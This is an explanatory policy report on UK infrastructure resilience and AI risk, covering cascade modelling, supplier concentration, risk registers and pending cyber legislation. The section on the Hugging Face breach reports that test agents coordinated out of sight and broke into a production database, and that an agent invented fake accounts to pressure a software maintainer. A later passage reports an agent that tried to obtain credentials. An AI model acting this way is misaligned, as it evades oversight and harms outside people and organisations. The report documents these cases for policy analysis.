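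Incident reporting laws may not reveal AI's role in failures of essential services. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, notes that EU and US reporting laws will cover AI failures that are also IT or cyber incidents, but that neither was designed for AI. The US law dates from 2022 and is still not in operation. If a storm led a water company's AI system to recommend the wrong chemical dose, the company might have to report the unsafe water but not the AI's involvement.

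AISI is well placed to collect this information, because it can't punish anyone for what they admit. It could ask operators for confidential reports of near misses, such as a bad recommendation that staff caught in time, and publish the patterns without naming companies. A water company would learn more about its own risks from those reports than from another survey of what firms say to their shareholders.

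### Where the benefits are worth the risk

Refusing to use AI also carries risks. Pumps fail without warning, staff miss things, and an unnoticed fault can cut off a hospital's power just as an attack can. AI should be compared with the people and alarms a service has now, which are also imperfect.

AI can make breast screening more efficient when it is used carefully. In a large Swedish trial, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly divided about 80,000 women between ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, and screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read each one. Screening with AI detected slightly more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists, who still made the final decisions. The mammography experiment shows that wrong suggestions can badly mislead radiologists, so the benefit depends on the AI being right most of the time and on the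 hospital checking that it stays right.

Early fault detection is the strongest case for using AI in industry. CISA and its partners give a hypothetical example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. These targets are plausible, though they are not measured results, and a wrong prediction would usually mean only that engineers replaced a part too early.

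False alarms could still spoil it. Suppose that a company has 1,000 pumps, 10 of which are about to fail. An AI system that catches 90% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones would raise about 59 alarms, of which only 9 would be real. If r is the share of pumps about to fail, s the share of those that the system catches and f the share of healthy pumps that it wrongly flags, the proportion of alarms that are real is

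rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f)

If 1% of pumps are failing (r), the system detects 90% of them (s), and it raises false alarms on 5% of healthy pumps (f), then 15% of alarms are real. Engineers who find nothing wrong six times out of seven will soon stop hurrying. Cutting false alarms to 1% of healthy pumps would raise the proportion of real alarms to 48%, a much bigger improvement than detecting every failing pump would bring. The agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults, and an operator should ask for both figures before buying a system.

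The case for using AI is weaker for chlorine dosing than for pumps. The possible savings are modest, a conventional controller already handles most of the dosing, and a mistake could make people ill. A water company with money for one AI project should spend it on the pumps. It could consider dosing later, once staff have seen how the AI behaves through a winter of storms and the separate safety equipment is in place. Letting AI change the dose without approval is not worth the risk, because it would save an operator only a few minutes each shift.

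## How a failure in one service spreads to others

In March 2025 a fire at the North Hyde electrical substation closed Heathrow airport. The UK Government (2025) cited the fire in its Resilience Action Plan that July and warned that a failure in one sector could have "cascading and catastrophic consequences" in others.

Planners can't fix every weakness at once, and they can't decide where to start from a list of faulty equipment alone. Two substations may have the same fault, but the one that supplies an airport or a hospital needs attention sooner. British planning is poor at this, according to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026. The committee found that most current plans deal with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, not several that happen together or set one another off.

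### Ways in which services depend on each other

The usual starting point is a 2001 paper by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly. They call a dependence physical when one service needs the material output of another. In their example, a railway carries coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity, so a problem that starts in one can spread to the other and back again.

Digital dependence, also called cyber dependence, means a service needs information from computers and networks. An electricity grid may have plenty of power and still be hard to run if operators in its control room can't see what the substations are doing.

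Two services are geographically dependent when they have equipment in the same place. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang beneath the same bridge, a fire there can cut both, even though neither needs the other to work.

In a common-cause failure, services fail together because they share a supplier, component or flaw. Rinaldi and his colleagues don't list this as a separate category. Their fourth category, logical dependence, covers links that run through human decisions, such as when cheap petrol leads more people to drive and congests the roads. Common-cause failure resembles geographic dependence, but it can affect services that are far apart. Computers at a hospital in Cornwall and a port in Scotland can fail in the same minute if both run the same faulty software.

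Each kind of dependence needs a different remedy. A generator protects against the loss of mains power, and a second cable along another route protects against a fire under the bridge. Neither helps if the same software controls both the main system and the backup.

### A model of spreading losses

Haimes and Jiang proposed a way to calculate these effects in 2001, in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. They adapted the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who had described how each industry in an economy uses the output of others. Their inoperability input-output model comes down to one equation:

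q = Aq + c

Here q lists the fraction of output that each service loses in total, and c lists the direct damage. A is a table of numbers showing how strongly a loss in one service affects another. Solving for q gives

q = (I − A)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Take an invented case with two services. Any loss of water adds 0.1 of itself to electricity's loss, perhaps because power stations need cooling water. Any loss of electricity adds 0.4 of itself to water's loss, because pumps need power. If a storm directly removes 20% of electricity, water loses 0.4 × 20% = 8%. That costs electricity another 0.8%, which costs water another 0.32%, and so on. Each trip round the loop multiplies the loss by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the additions soon become tiny. Electricity's total loss is

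0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.04) = 20.8%

and water's is 0.4 of that, or 8.3%. The table adds two other cases. In the last, both services rely on one AI supplier, whose failure directly removes 20% of each.

| Direct damage | Total loss of electricity | Total loss of water |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of electricity | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| 20% of water | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| 20% of both | 22.9% | 29.2% |

If the two services matter equally, a planner with money for one repair should protect electricity first, because the same direct damage to it causes more total loss.

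The best protection also changes when services share a supplier. Suppose the water company buys enough generators to run its pumps without the grid, which reduces water's dependence on power from 0.4 to zero. Water would lose nothing after the storm, but it would still lose 20% after the supplier's failure, because most of that damage did not come through the grid. A planner who studies only the links between services would miss this damage.

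The model probably understates the harm from a shared supplier. Apart from rounding, the last row of the table is the sum of the two rows above it, but two failures at once can do more harm than that, since engineers who would have helped the water company may be busy restoring the grid.

### Where the numbers come from

The values in A are hard to obtain. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors* (Haimes et al., 2005) notes that a model based on Leontief's work can use data on trade between industries that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis already publishes. Researchers can therefore model a whole country without surveying individual facilities.

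But an emergency planner needs to know whether the water company's pumps will stop, which these data don't measure. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage* (2025) sets out the standard conversion, in which each entry of A becomes the share of one industry's output that another industry buys. The calculation then traces lost sales back to suppliers, so it would show how much business the water company loses when power stations stop buying water.

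Dietzenbacher and Miller made a related criticism in 2015, which *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) explains. They showed that dividing each industry's lost output in Leontief's ordinary model by its original output gives the same answer as the inoperability model. Calling the result inoperability doesn't explain anything more about how the services physically work.

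Engineers can fill in A themselves from what they know about pumps and power supplies. This suits the purpose better, but the results are only as good as their estimates.

### Time, stocks and sudden failure

Haimes and Jiang described their linear equation as a first-order approximation. It assumes that twice the damage causes twice the loss, and it gives the final state but not how long the services take to reach it. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) uses a version that calculates each service's loss from the losses one time step earlier. This version shows how losses change over time, but it still treats the effects as proportional.

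This proportion does not hold when a service has stocks or backup supplies. A water works might have enough diesel to run its generators for 24 hours, and a reservoir that can supply the town for another 12. Customers would notice nothing in a 16-hour power cut, but would have no water for the last four hours of a 40-hour cut. With the figure of 0.4 from the earlier example, the equation would wrongly put the water loss at about 40% in both cases.

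Equipment also has thresholds, so a pump may run normally until the voltage drops below a certain level and then stop. Customers may also switch to substitutes such as bottled water. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes another economic method, computable general equilibrium modelling, which can include such substitution and effects that are out of proportion to the damage.

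Network simulations account for thresholds and stocks by representing each pumping station, power line and substation separately. At each step, the program calculates where power and water can flow and reduces the stored fuel and water. It switches off anything pushed past its limit, which may overload something else, and then repeats the calculation. Researchers can run the simulation thousands of times with different starting failures to find the few that spread furthest. *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, by Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, combines this approach with the inoperability model for a power grid and a water network that can be in several states, not just working or failed.

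These simulations need details that only operators have, such as which substation feeds which pump and how much diesel each backup generator has. A single wrong entry, such as listing a broken generator as working, can make a disastrous failure look harmless. The simple equation is still useful for quickly comparing sectors before anyone spends months building a simulation.

### The government's map of infrastructure

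The UK government collects some of this information in its CNI Knowledge Base. Departments supply the data using the common method, which starts from essential functions and ends by assessing how a system's failure would affect other sectors. Analysts can view the results on a map or as a network diagram. The NCSC told industry in 2023 that only government officials with the right security clearance could use the Knowledge Base.

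Ministers gave the example in the 2025 plan of a data centre or transport hub that depends on a single power source. The Knowledge Base should reveal this dependence to the department responsible for the site, even though the power source belongs to another sector.

In a written answer in October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025), Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, said that the tool's roll-out across government was complete. He said that the tool covers physical and "logical" systems and the systems that support them, and that departments were already using it to study the possible effects of threats and hazards. The government was still adding features and users, he said.

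The public can't tell how complete the data are or whether the tool has changed any decision. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the plan's first year, doesn't mention the tool. Secrecy is reasonable, because a map of every single point of failure would be very useful to an enemy. But ministers could publish how many serious dependencies departments have found and fixed without saying where they are.

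The secrecy causes a more practical problem for operators. A water company knows which substation supplies its works, but may not know that its backup telephone line depends on the same substation. The company may not find out until a power cut unless an official with access to the map warns it.

Ministers also promised to use the tool's findings to close gaps in the rules for different sectors. That work has moved more slowly. In 2026 a Treasury official told a UK parliamentary committee that the Cabinet Office was still mapping resilience standards across all CNI sectors and would finish by the end of the year.

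### The CrowdStrike failure

Two recent failures show how well these ideas match real events. AI caused neither of them.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its security software, and Windows computers that installed it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. It still caused widespread disruption because many organisations that run essential services used the same product. In England, the update disrupted the record systems used by most GP practices.

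This was a common-cause failure, in which the surgeries' computers failed for the same reason rather than bringing one another down. In the model, the damage therefore belongs in c, the direct losses. A list of the software each service uses would have helped more than a map of which services supply one another, which would have given little warning of the failure.

The event also shows why a model needs to include time. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, so the disruption lasted much longer than the fault.

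### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread mainly within one service, electricity. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, voltage on the Spanish grid was already rising when the blackout began. In the 20 seconds after 12:32:57, three groups of generators disconnected, removing 2,010 megawatts.

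Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. Some of those that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that engineers use to control voltage. Without them the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

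The automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when there is too little power but could not stop a collapse that began with excess voltage. Grid staff could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, but had to connect them manually. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest.

According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, which was all the demand on both mainland grids. The first three disconnections were about 8% of the Spanish figure. In the invented two-service example, a direct loss of 8% would have grown to only 8.3%. A linear model fitted to normal days would not have predicted the collapse, but a simulation that included each generator's cut-off voltage might have.

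But such a simulation would have needed accurate settings. The panel found that many generators' protection settings did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. It blamed a combination of factors rather than a single root cause.

Grid staff took 16 hours to restore supply in Spain and 12 in Portugal, so a hospital with fuel for ten hours would have run out in either country. The panel's job was to explain the failure of the grid, so its findings don't include measurements of how the loss of electricity affected water, telephones or trains. The blackout is therefore a much better test of the model's assumption of proportional losses than of the numbers in A.

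### Reliance on a few AI and cloud companies

The best British evidence that firms share suppliers comes from finance. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most commonly named suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms listed and 44% of the AI model providers. These percentages reflect how often firms named a supplier and do not measure how badly firms would suffer without it. In the 2025 plan, ministers accepted that the failure of one of these companies could affect the whole financial system, and promised that the financial regulators would oversee the most critical suppliers.

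Different sectors also depend on the same cloud companies. When Amazon Web Services had a major fault in October 2025, customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the UK tax authority's website had trouble at the same time.

The evidence on AI is much thinner outside finance. The annual reports of listed companies show that many operators use AI but not which companies supply it. Nobody appears to have published a count of the British waterworks, power companies or hospitals that would lose an important function if one AI company failed.

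Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the American order of June 2026 was close to a live test of how a failure spreads between services, but the models had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have depended on them yet. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much more serious.

Concentration can be dangerous even when the shared supplier is reliable. Suppose that ten water companies each use a different AI supplier, and that each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten companies are hit in the same year is

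0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is practically zero. If all ten use one supplier with the same record, the chance is 1%. The average number of companies hit per year is 0.1 in both cases, so no single company has a reason to object to the shared supplier. It may even be safer for each of them, because a large company can afford better engineers. The extra risk falls on the country, which has ten towns in trouble at once and a limited number of water tankers.

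Buying from different AI companies may not separate the risks either, because two suppliers can run their models in the same cloud company's data centres. The Knowledge Base is the obvious place to record these shared dependencies, since it already includes supporting systems, but public descriptions of it don't mention AI suppliers.

The danger from relying on a shared cloud company is currently well supported by evidence, while the danger from relying on a shared AI company is plausible but largely unmeasured. The harm from losing an AI system depends largely on what it does. A water company could go a month without one that only predicts which pumps need maintenance, with little harm. But if the AI runs the pumps and nobody on the night shift has ever run them by hand, an outage may leave the town with only the water in its reservoir.

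## How the findings enter UK national security planning

In April 2026 an AISI test result led to a public warning from a cabinet minister within days. AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos model "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, quoted this finding on 15 April in an open letter to business leaders, along with AISI's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, not every eight. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, she asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, told all businesses to rehearse their response to an attack, and recommended several NCSC services. The letter did not require any business to act, including infrastructure operators such as water companies.

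This is one of the best documented cases of a finding passing through government, though outsiders can see only the finding and Kendall's letter. Before such a letter, the NCSC would normally compare what the model can do with what the agency knows about attackers, and officials would advise ministers, but the papers from both steps are secret.

| Step | What the public can see | What stays secret |
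|---|---|---|
| AISI measures a capability | Scores for some models | Dangerous methods, and often which models AISI has |
| The NCSC assesses the threat | General warnings and advice | Intelligence about particular attackers and targets |
| Ministers and lead departments decide | Letters, speeches, budgets and bills | Officials' advice, cabinet committee papers and most sector plans |
| Operators receive advice or duties | Guidance and regulations | Private warnings about one company's weaknesses |

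Lead departments' decisions are the hardest to follow. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs would have to judge whether the Mythos result required more than a letter to water companies. It does not appear to have published a conclusion. It may have studied the result and decided that the existing rules were enough, or it may never have looked at it.

### The risk assessment and the public register

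The government ranks the dangers facing the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register, for local emergency planners and businesses to use.

For each danger, the lead department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the most serious version of the event that experts consider plausible, leaving out extremely unlikely ones. Officials then rate the scenario's likelihood and potential harm, each from one to five. The table shows the scales from the 2023 register, with two of its several measures of harm.

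| Level | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Analysts estimate likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over the next two years for deliberate attacks. For an attack, they consider potential attackers' intent and capability, and how vulnerable the target is. AISI's results are most useful for judging capability. The government does not appear to have said whether or how a score on a cyber range changes an entry in the assessment.

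A cyber attack on infrastructure could come near the top of the cost scale. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, estimated that such an attack could temporarily add more than £30 billion to government borrowing, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). Borrowing differs from economic cost, but the figure gives an idea of how large the cost could be.

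The register mainly covers acute risks, which are events with a beginning and an end, such as floods. The government treats long-running dangers, such as antibiotic resistance, as chronic risks. It classed AI as one in the 2023 register and covered it again in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. The January 2025 register has scenarios for cyber attacks on services such as electricity and health, and an attacker in any of them might use AI. But it has no scenario in which an AI agent causes an emergency by itself. The classified assessment may have one.

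Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual changes, such as growing dependence on a few suppliers, but is a poor fit for sudden incidents, such as an agent disabling a hospital's records. Planners can reasonably reply that they prepare for consequences as well as causes, and that a hospital without its records needs the same paper forms whatever the cause. But an agent incident also raises questions that a flood does not, such as who can switch the agent off, and without a scenario no department has to answer them in advance.

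### Why past events are a weak guide

British planners have misjudged a fast-moving danger before. The peer who opened the House of Lords (2023) debate on its Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) recalled officials' claim that other governments regarded the British risk assessment as a gold standard. The assessment had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but officials expected influenza. They thought a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people, but Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 by the time of the debate.

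The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended that planners consider a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case. This approach would suit AI well, because different preparations are needed for a criminal using a model to break into a water company, an agent straying into a control network, and a failure at a shared AI supplier.

The absence of past attacks is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If a certain kind of attack had a yearly chance of p, the probability of ten years in a row without one would be (1 − p)¹⁰. That is still about 5% when p is 26%, so ten years without an attack cannot confidently rule out a yearly chance as high as one in four.

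The chance may also be rising. If p is the chance in the first year and it doubles every year, the chance of at least one attack in n years is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − 2p)(1 − 4p) … (1 − 2ⁿ⁻¹p)

With p at 1%, this comes to 28% over five years, which is level 5 on the register's scale. A planner who assumed a constant 1% would get 4.9%, or level 3. Over two years the figures are 3.0% and 2.0%, both level 3. The two-year period used for deliberate attacks therefore misses most of the growth unless officials revise their estimate often. An attack by an agent that nobody told to attack doesn't clearly count as either deliberate or accidental, so the choice of period is also uncertain.

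These numbers are invented. AISI has measured how quickly AI's cyber skills improve, but doubling those skills would not necessarily double the chance of an attack, which also depends on what attackers want and how well operators defend themselves. Near misses would be better evidence than past disasters or test scores, because they should be more common than disasters and, unlike tests, they happen on real systems.

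### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They reached its production database, which holds the data behind its live service, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The test involved about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that they used a message board to exchange 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

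OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI was best able to explain the attack, but did not work out until 20 July, about a week after it ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then reported incidents of its own on 30 July, and AISI reported on 4 August that agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* says that one of AISI's agents researched a volunteer who maintained a piece of software, then invented several accounts to make it look as though others supported its proposed change. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached,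 warns AI minister*.

Mondaq points out that none of the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in July and August happened in ordinary commercial use. The testers had reduced the models' safeguards or given the models unusual freedom. That should only somewhat reassure a hospital using an office assistant, because the agents damaged the interests of parties outside the tests. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable objects to calling such agents "rogue" because he thinks the word deflects blame. The people who configured the tests made choices that allowed the attacks.

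Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the incidents by calling for real-time oversight of AI and clear plans for when it behaves unexpectedly. He warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack similar to Australia's breach in June.

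### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the main way ministers could turn advice to operators into duties. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 to amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reported that Parliament had not finished with the Bill when the session ended in April 2026, so the government carried it over to the next session. At the start of December, the two Houses were still exchanging amendments.

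Besides operators of essential services, the 2018 regulations already cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament* lists the additions:

- medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT;
- data centres above a certain size;
- companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electricity use, for example by deciding when customers' smart appliances run;
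- critical suppliers, meaning companies whose failure could seriously disrupt the economy or society.

Under the Bill, regulators would choose the critical suppliers and could hold them to security standards. This is the closest the Bill comes to addressing the reliance of many operators on one AI company, since a regulator could designate that company. But the regulator would first have to know how many operators depended on it.

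Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, an organisation would have 24 hours after learning of a significant incident to notify its regulator and the NCSC, and 72 hours to send a report, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). The present rules allow 72 hours for the first notice and cover only incidents that have caused harm, while the Bill would also cover incidents capable of causing it. If an intruder reached a water company's controllers and left without changing anything, the company would probably have to report it under the Bill but not under the present rules. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that the government had broadened the test again by adding to the data that companies must consider.

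The largest possible fine under the 2018 regulations is £17 million. As introduced, the Bill raised it to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A water company with a turnover below £425 million would face the same maximum as now. A cloud company with a turnover of £50 billion could in theory be fined £2 billion.

Ministers would also gain the power to give orders when a cyber threat endangers national security. They could tell a company to monitor its systems more closely or to separate a high-risk network from the rest. After a result like the one on Mythos, a minister could require a power company to act instead of sending it a letter, if the threat met the legal test.

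Members of the House of Lords have tried to extend the Bill. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to give AISI statutory powers. Lord Birt argued that the Bill left out too much of the economy and proposed a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend adding new sectors. The government rejected a single regulator. One regulator might spot a risk common to hospitals and railways that separate regulators would miss, though it would take years to learn what the water regulator already knows about water treatment.

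The government proposed 64 amendments of its own. Lord Holmes complained that they would let ministers set up a scheme under which companies might have to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing technology contracts. The scheme could keep a risky supplier out of critical services, but it could also delay a hospital that urgently needed to replace a failing system.

### The promises of October and what followed

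On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office said ministers would explore changes to the Bill and the wider rules to deal with AI that escapes human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that incident reporting was still under consideration. If it became compulsory, it might apply to the operators who suffered an incident but not to the companies whose AI had caused it.

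Her criticism was accurate when she made it, but a week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would do. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. She said the Bill could treat a developer as a critical supplier because an energy company used its model. She feared that this would delay model releases in Britain, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance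 of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law of this kind during those delays, so something else must have caused them, but the EU figure suggests that stricter rules could add to them.

In *Cyber security*, Miller thought the clause did too little. He works for HelmGuard, which began monitoring its own agents and caught one trying to obtain secret credentials from a live system. The company's defences blocked the attempt. He wrote that under the Bill, a company would report a near miss like that voluntarily, if at all. The clause applies to incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control", and he objected that a company can't lose oversight it never had. When MPs debated the clause in November, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and he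 said he might have to write to her.

Smith and Miller can both be right, because a clause can give ministers wide powers over developers and still require very little of developers until ministers use those powers. So the government has partly answered Polo's complaint about powers, although the Bill is not yet law. The government has promised a consultation but does not appear to have given dates, and no AI developer yet has a duty under the Bill to report anything.

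Near misses are the more serious gap for operators. If an AI maintenance agent at a water company tried to log in to the control network and a firewall stopped it, other water companies using the same agent would want to know, but the first company might keep quiet for fear of a fine. Parliament could require companies to report near misses but bar regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its report, unless it had been reckless. The aviation industry has long protected people who report their own mistakes, and it has learned a great deal from their reports.

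Howse reported in September that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such restrictions would go well beyond investigating incidents, and could deprive defenders of a model that attackers abroad still had.

### What an agent response unit has to settle

The October Budget gave £40 million to the National Agentic Security Unit, but the government does not appear to have said when the unit will open, who will run it or what powers it will have. The NCSC, AISI and DCMS, the culture and media department, are also working together on "robust ways" to respond to such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

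The NCSC's interim advice, reported in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, asks organisations that use AI agents to make it as easy as possible for others to identify where the activity comes from. If an agent got into a hospital trust's network at night, for example, staff might see unusual logins but be unable to tell whether a person or an agent was behind them. If the agent's owner had followed the advice, the trust could find out whom to call. However, criminals won't label their agents, and Hugging Face's experience shows that even a developer may not recognise its own agent.

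Somebody then has to stop the agent, and who can do that depends on where it is running:

| Where the agent runs | Who can stop it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the trust's own systems | The trust | Staff may lose a tool that they need that night |
| On a developer's computers | The developer | The developer may be abroad, asleep or unaware |
| On a criminal's computers, using a company's model | The company, by closing the account | The criminal may open another |
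| On a criminal's computers, using an open-weight model | The criminal, or police who can reach the machines | The trust may only be able to block the agent's traffic |

The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on their own agents. Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta wants ministers to consider kill switches for AI under the Bill. A switch would help with the first two cases in the table but not the last. It would also be a tempting target, since an attacker who could trigger it might disable every hospital that relied on the model.

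The unit would need a contact at each major developer who could act at any hour, and an agreement on what information the developer would hand over. OpenAI took about three months to tell the Australian government about the June breach. AISI handled its own incident better, telling GitHub, the site where one of its agents had contacted people, before publishing its report. GitHub then suspended the agent's account and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and tell the affected users. AISI already talks to the leading developers every day, so the unit would be wise to use those contacts.

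Meanwhile the hospital has to keep treating patients. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises NCSC guidance of 1 October on recovering from highly disruptive attacks. An organisation should first restore "minimum viable operations", the least it needs to keep working, and rebuild the rest later. For the trust, that might mean emergency care, blood tests and paper records. Managers have to decide this before an attack, because an agent could spread through a network before they had time to meet.

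The new unit could make the response worse if night staff who can't tell an agent from a human intruder had to choose which of two government bodies to call. The simplest arrangement would be for the trust to call the NCSC, as it would after any serious attack, and for the NCSC to bring in the unit's specialists. The unit would then not have to build a national incident service with £40 million.

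### The House of Lords report and the government's reply

On 16 November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready? Building a culture of resilience*. The committee criticised plans that deal with one emergency at a time as part of a harsher judgement of British planning, which The National quoted in its headline *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026). The committee also said that ministers appeared complacent and should stop being "squeamish" about telling the public what might happen.

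Some of the House of Lords committee's strongest evidence concerned reliance on a few suppliers. Nine companies supply 94.5% of the food sold in British shops, through 131 distribution centres, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*. Baroness Coussins, who chairs the committee, said a cyber attack could lead to a power cut, then stop transport and empty shop shelves. Attackers have already spoiled food at European supermarkets by changing refrigerator temperature settings, ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* reported. The committee warned that AI could increase the scale and complexity of cyber threats.

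It made several recommendations:

- a cabinet minister with no job except resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer;
- a national resilience strategy within six months, and a yearly statement to Parliament by the prime minister;
- a legal duty on public and private organisations to run regular stress tests, including in energy, water and food;
- legal status and dependable funding for local resilience forums, the groups that coordinate emergency planning in each area.

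*UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026) gives the fullest account of the proposed stress tests. The tests would probably help a water company more than a new minister would. A company that had to run its works without its AI system for a day would find out whether the night shift still knew how. The test would be useful whatever caused the real failure, so nobody would have to predict what next year's models can do. Small operators would need help to pay for the tests, and a poorly designed test could become a formality that everybody passes.

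The case for a dedicated minister is weaker. Such a minister could settle disputes between departments, which matters when a power failure threatens the water supply. But AI policy, cyber policy and security already have separate ministers, and another could add to the confusion unless the prime minister gave the post clear authority over the others.

The government has replied only briefly so far. A Cabinet Office spokesperson thanked the committee and promised to review its report carefully, according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. The spokesperson also pointed to Be Ready, a campaign that encourages households to keep supplies of food and water, and to Albiston Shadow, a large home defence exercise in 2027. The exercise will test the response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. It would be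 a good opportunity to rehearse an incident involving an AI agent, though ministers have not said it will include one. Governments normally respond formally to Lords committees within two months, so a full response is due in January.

### The National Cyber Action Plan

The government had not published the National Cyber Action Plan by 3 December 2026. Kendall said in her April letter that it would be published soon, and Narayan promised it "soon" in October. In early December the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* said that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, would launch it the following week.

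The new plan will cover businesses and infrastructure as well as the public sector's own systems, which were the subject of the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026. The earlier plan, as quoted by POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, defines cyber resilience as an organisation's ability to keep delivering its services and protecting its data despite events such as cyber attacks.

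Ministers have already announced its main measure, a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and providers of critical national infrastructure. Medium and large businesses outside the ban would have to report ransomware attacks. Both changes need legislation, which the government plans to introduce in a separate National Security Bill. It has also promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses get NCSC services.

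Supporters of the ban on ransom payments hope criminals will stop attacking hospitals that can't pay. The ban may deter gangs that choose their victims carefully, though possibly only after several failed attacks. A state that wants to cause disruption won't care about the money, and the NCSC believes most of the incidents affecting British infrastructure have links to states.

The ban would also stop hospitals from paying a ransom as a last resort. A trust with no working backups and patients waiting for surgery might now decide to pay, even though criminals don't always restore what they have locked. Under the ban it would have to recover without their help, so ministers should make sure that hospitals have tested their backups before the ban takes effect.

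## How other countries connect AI testing and infrastructure protection

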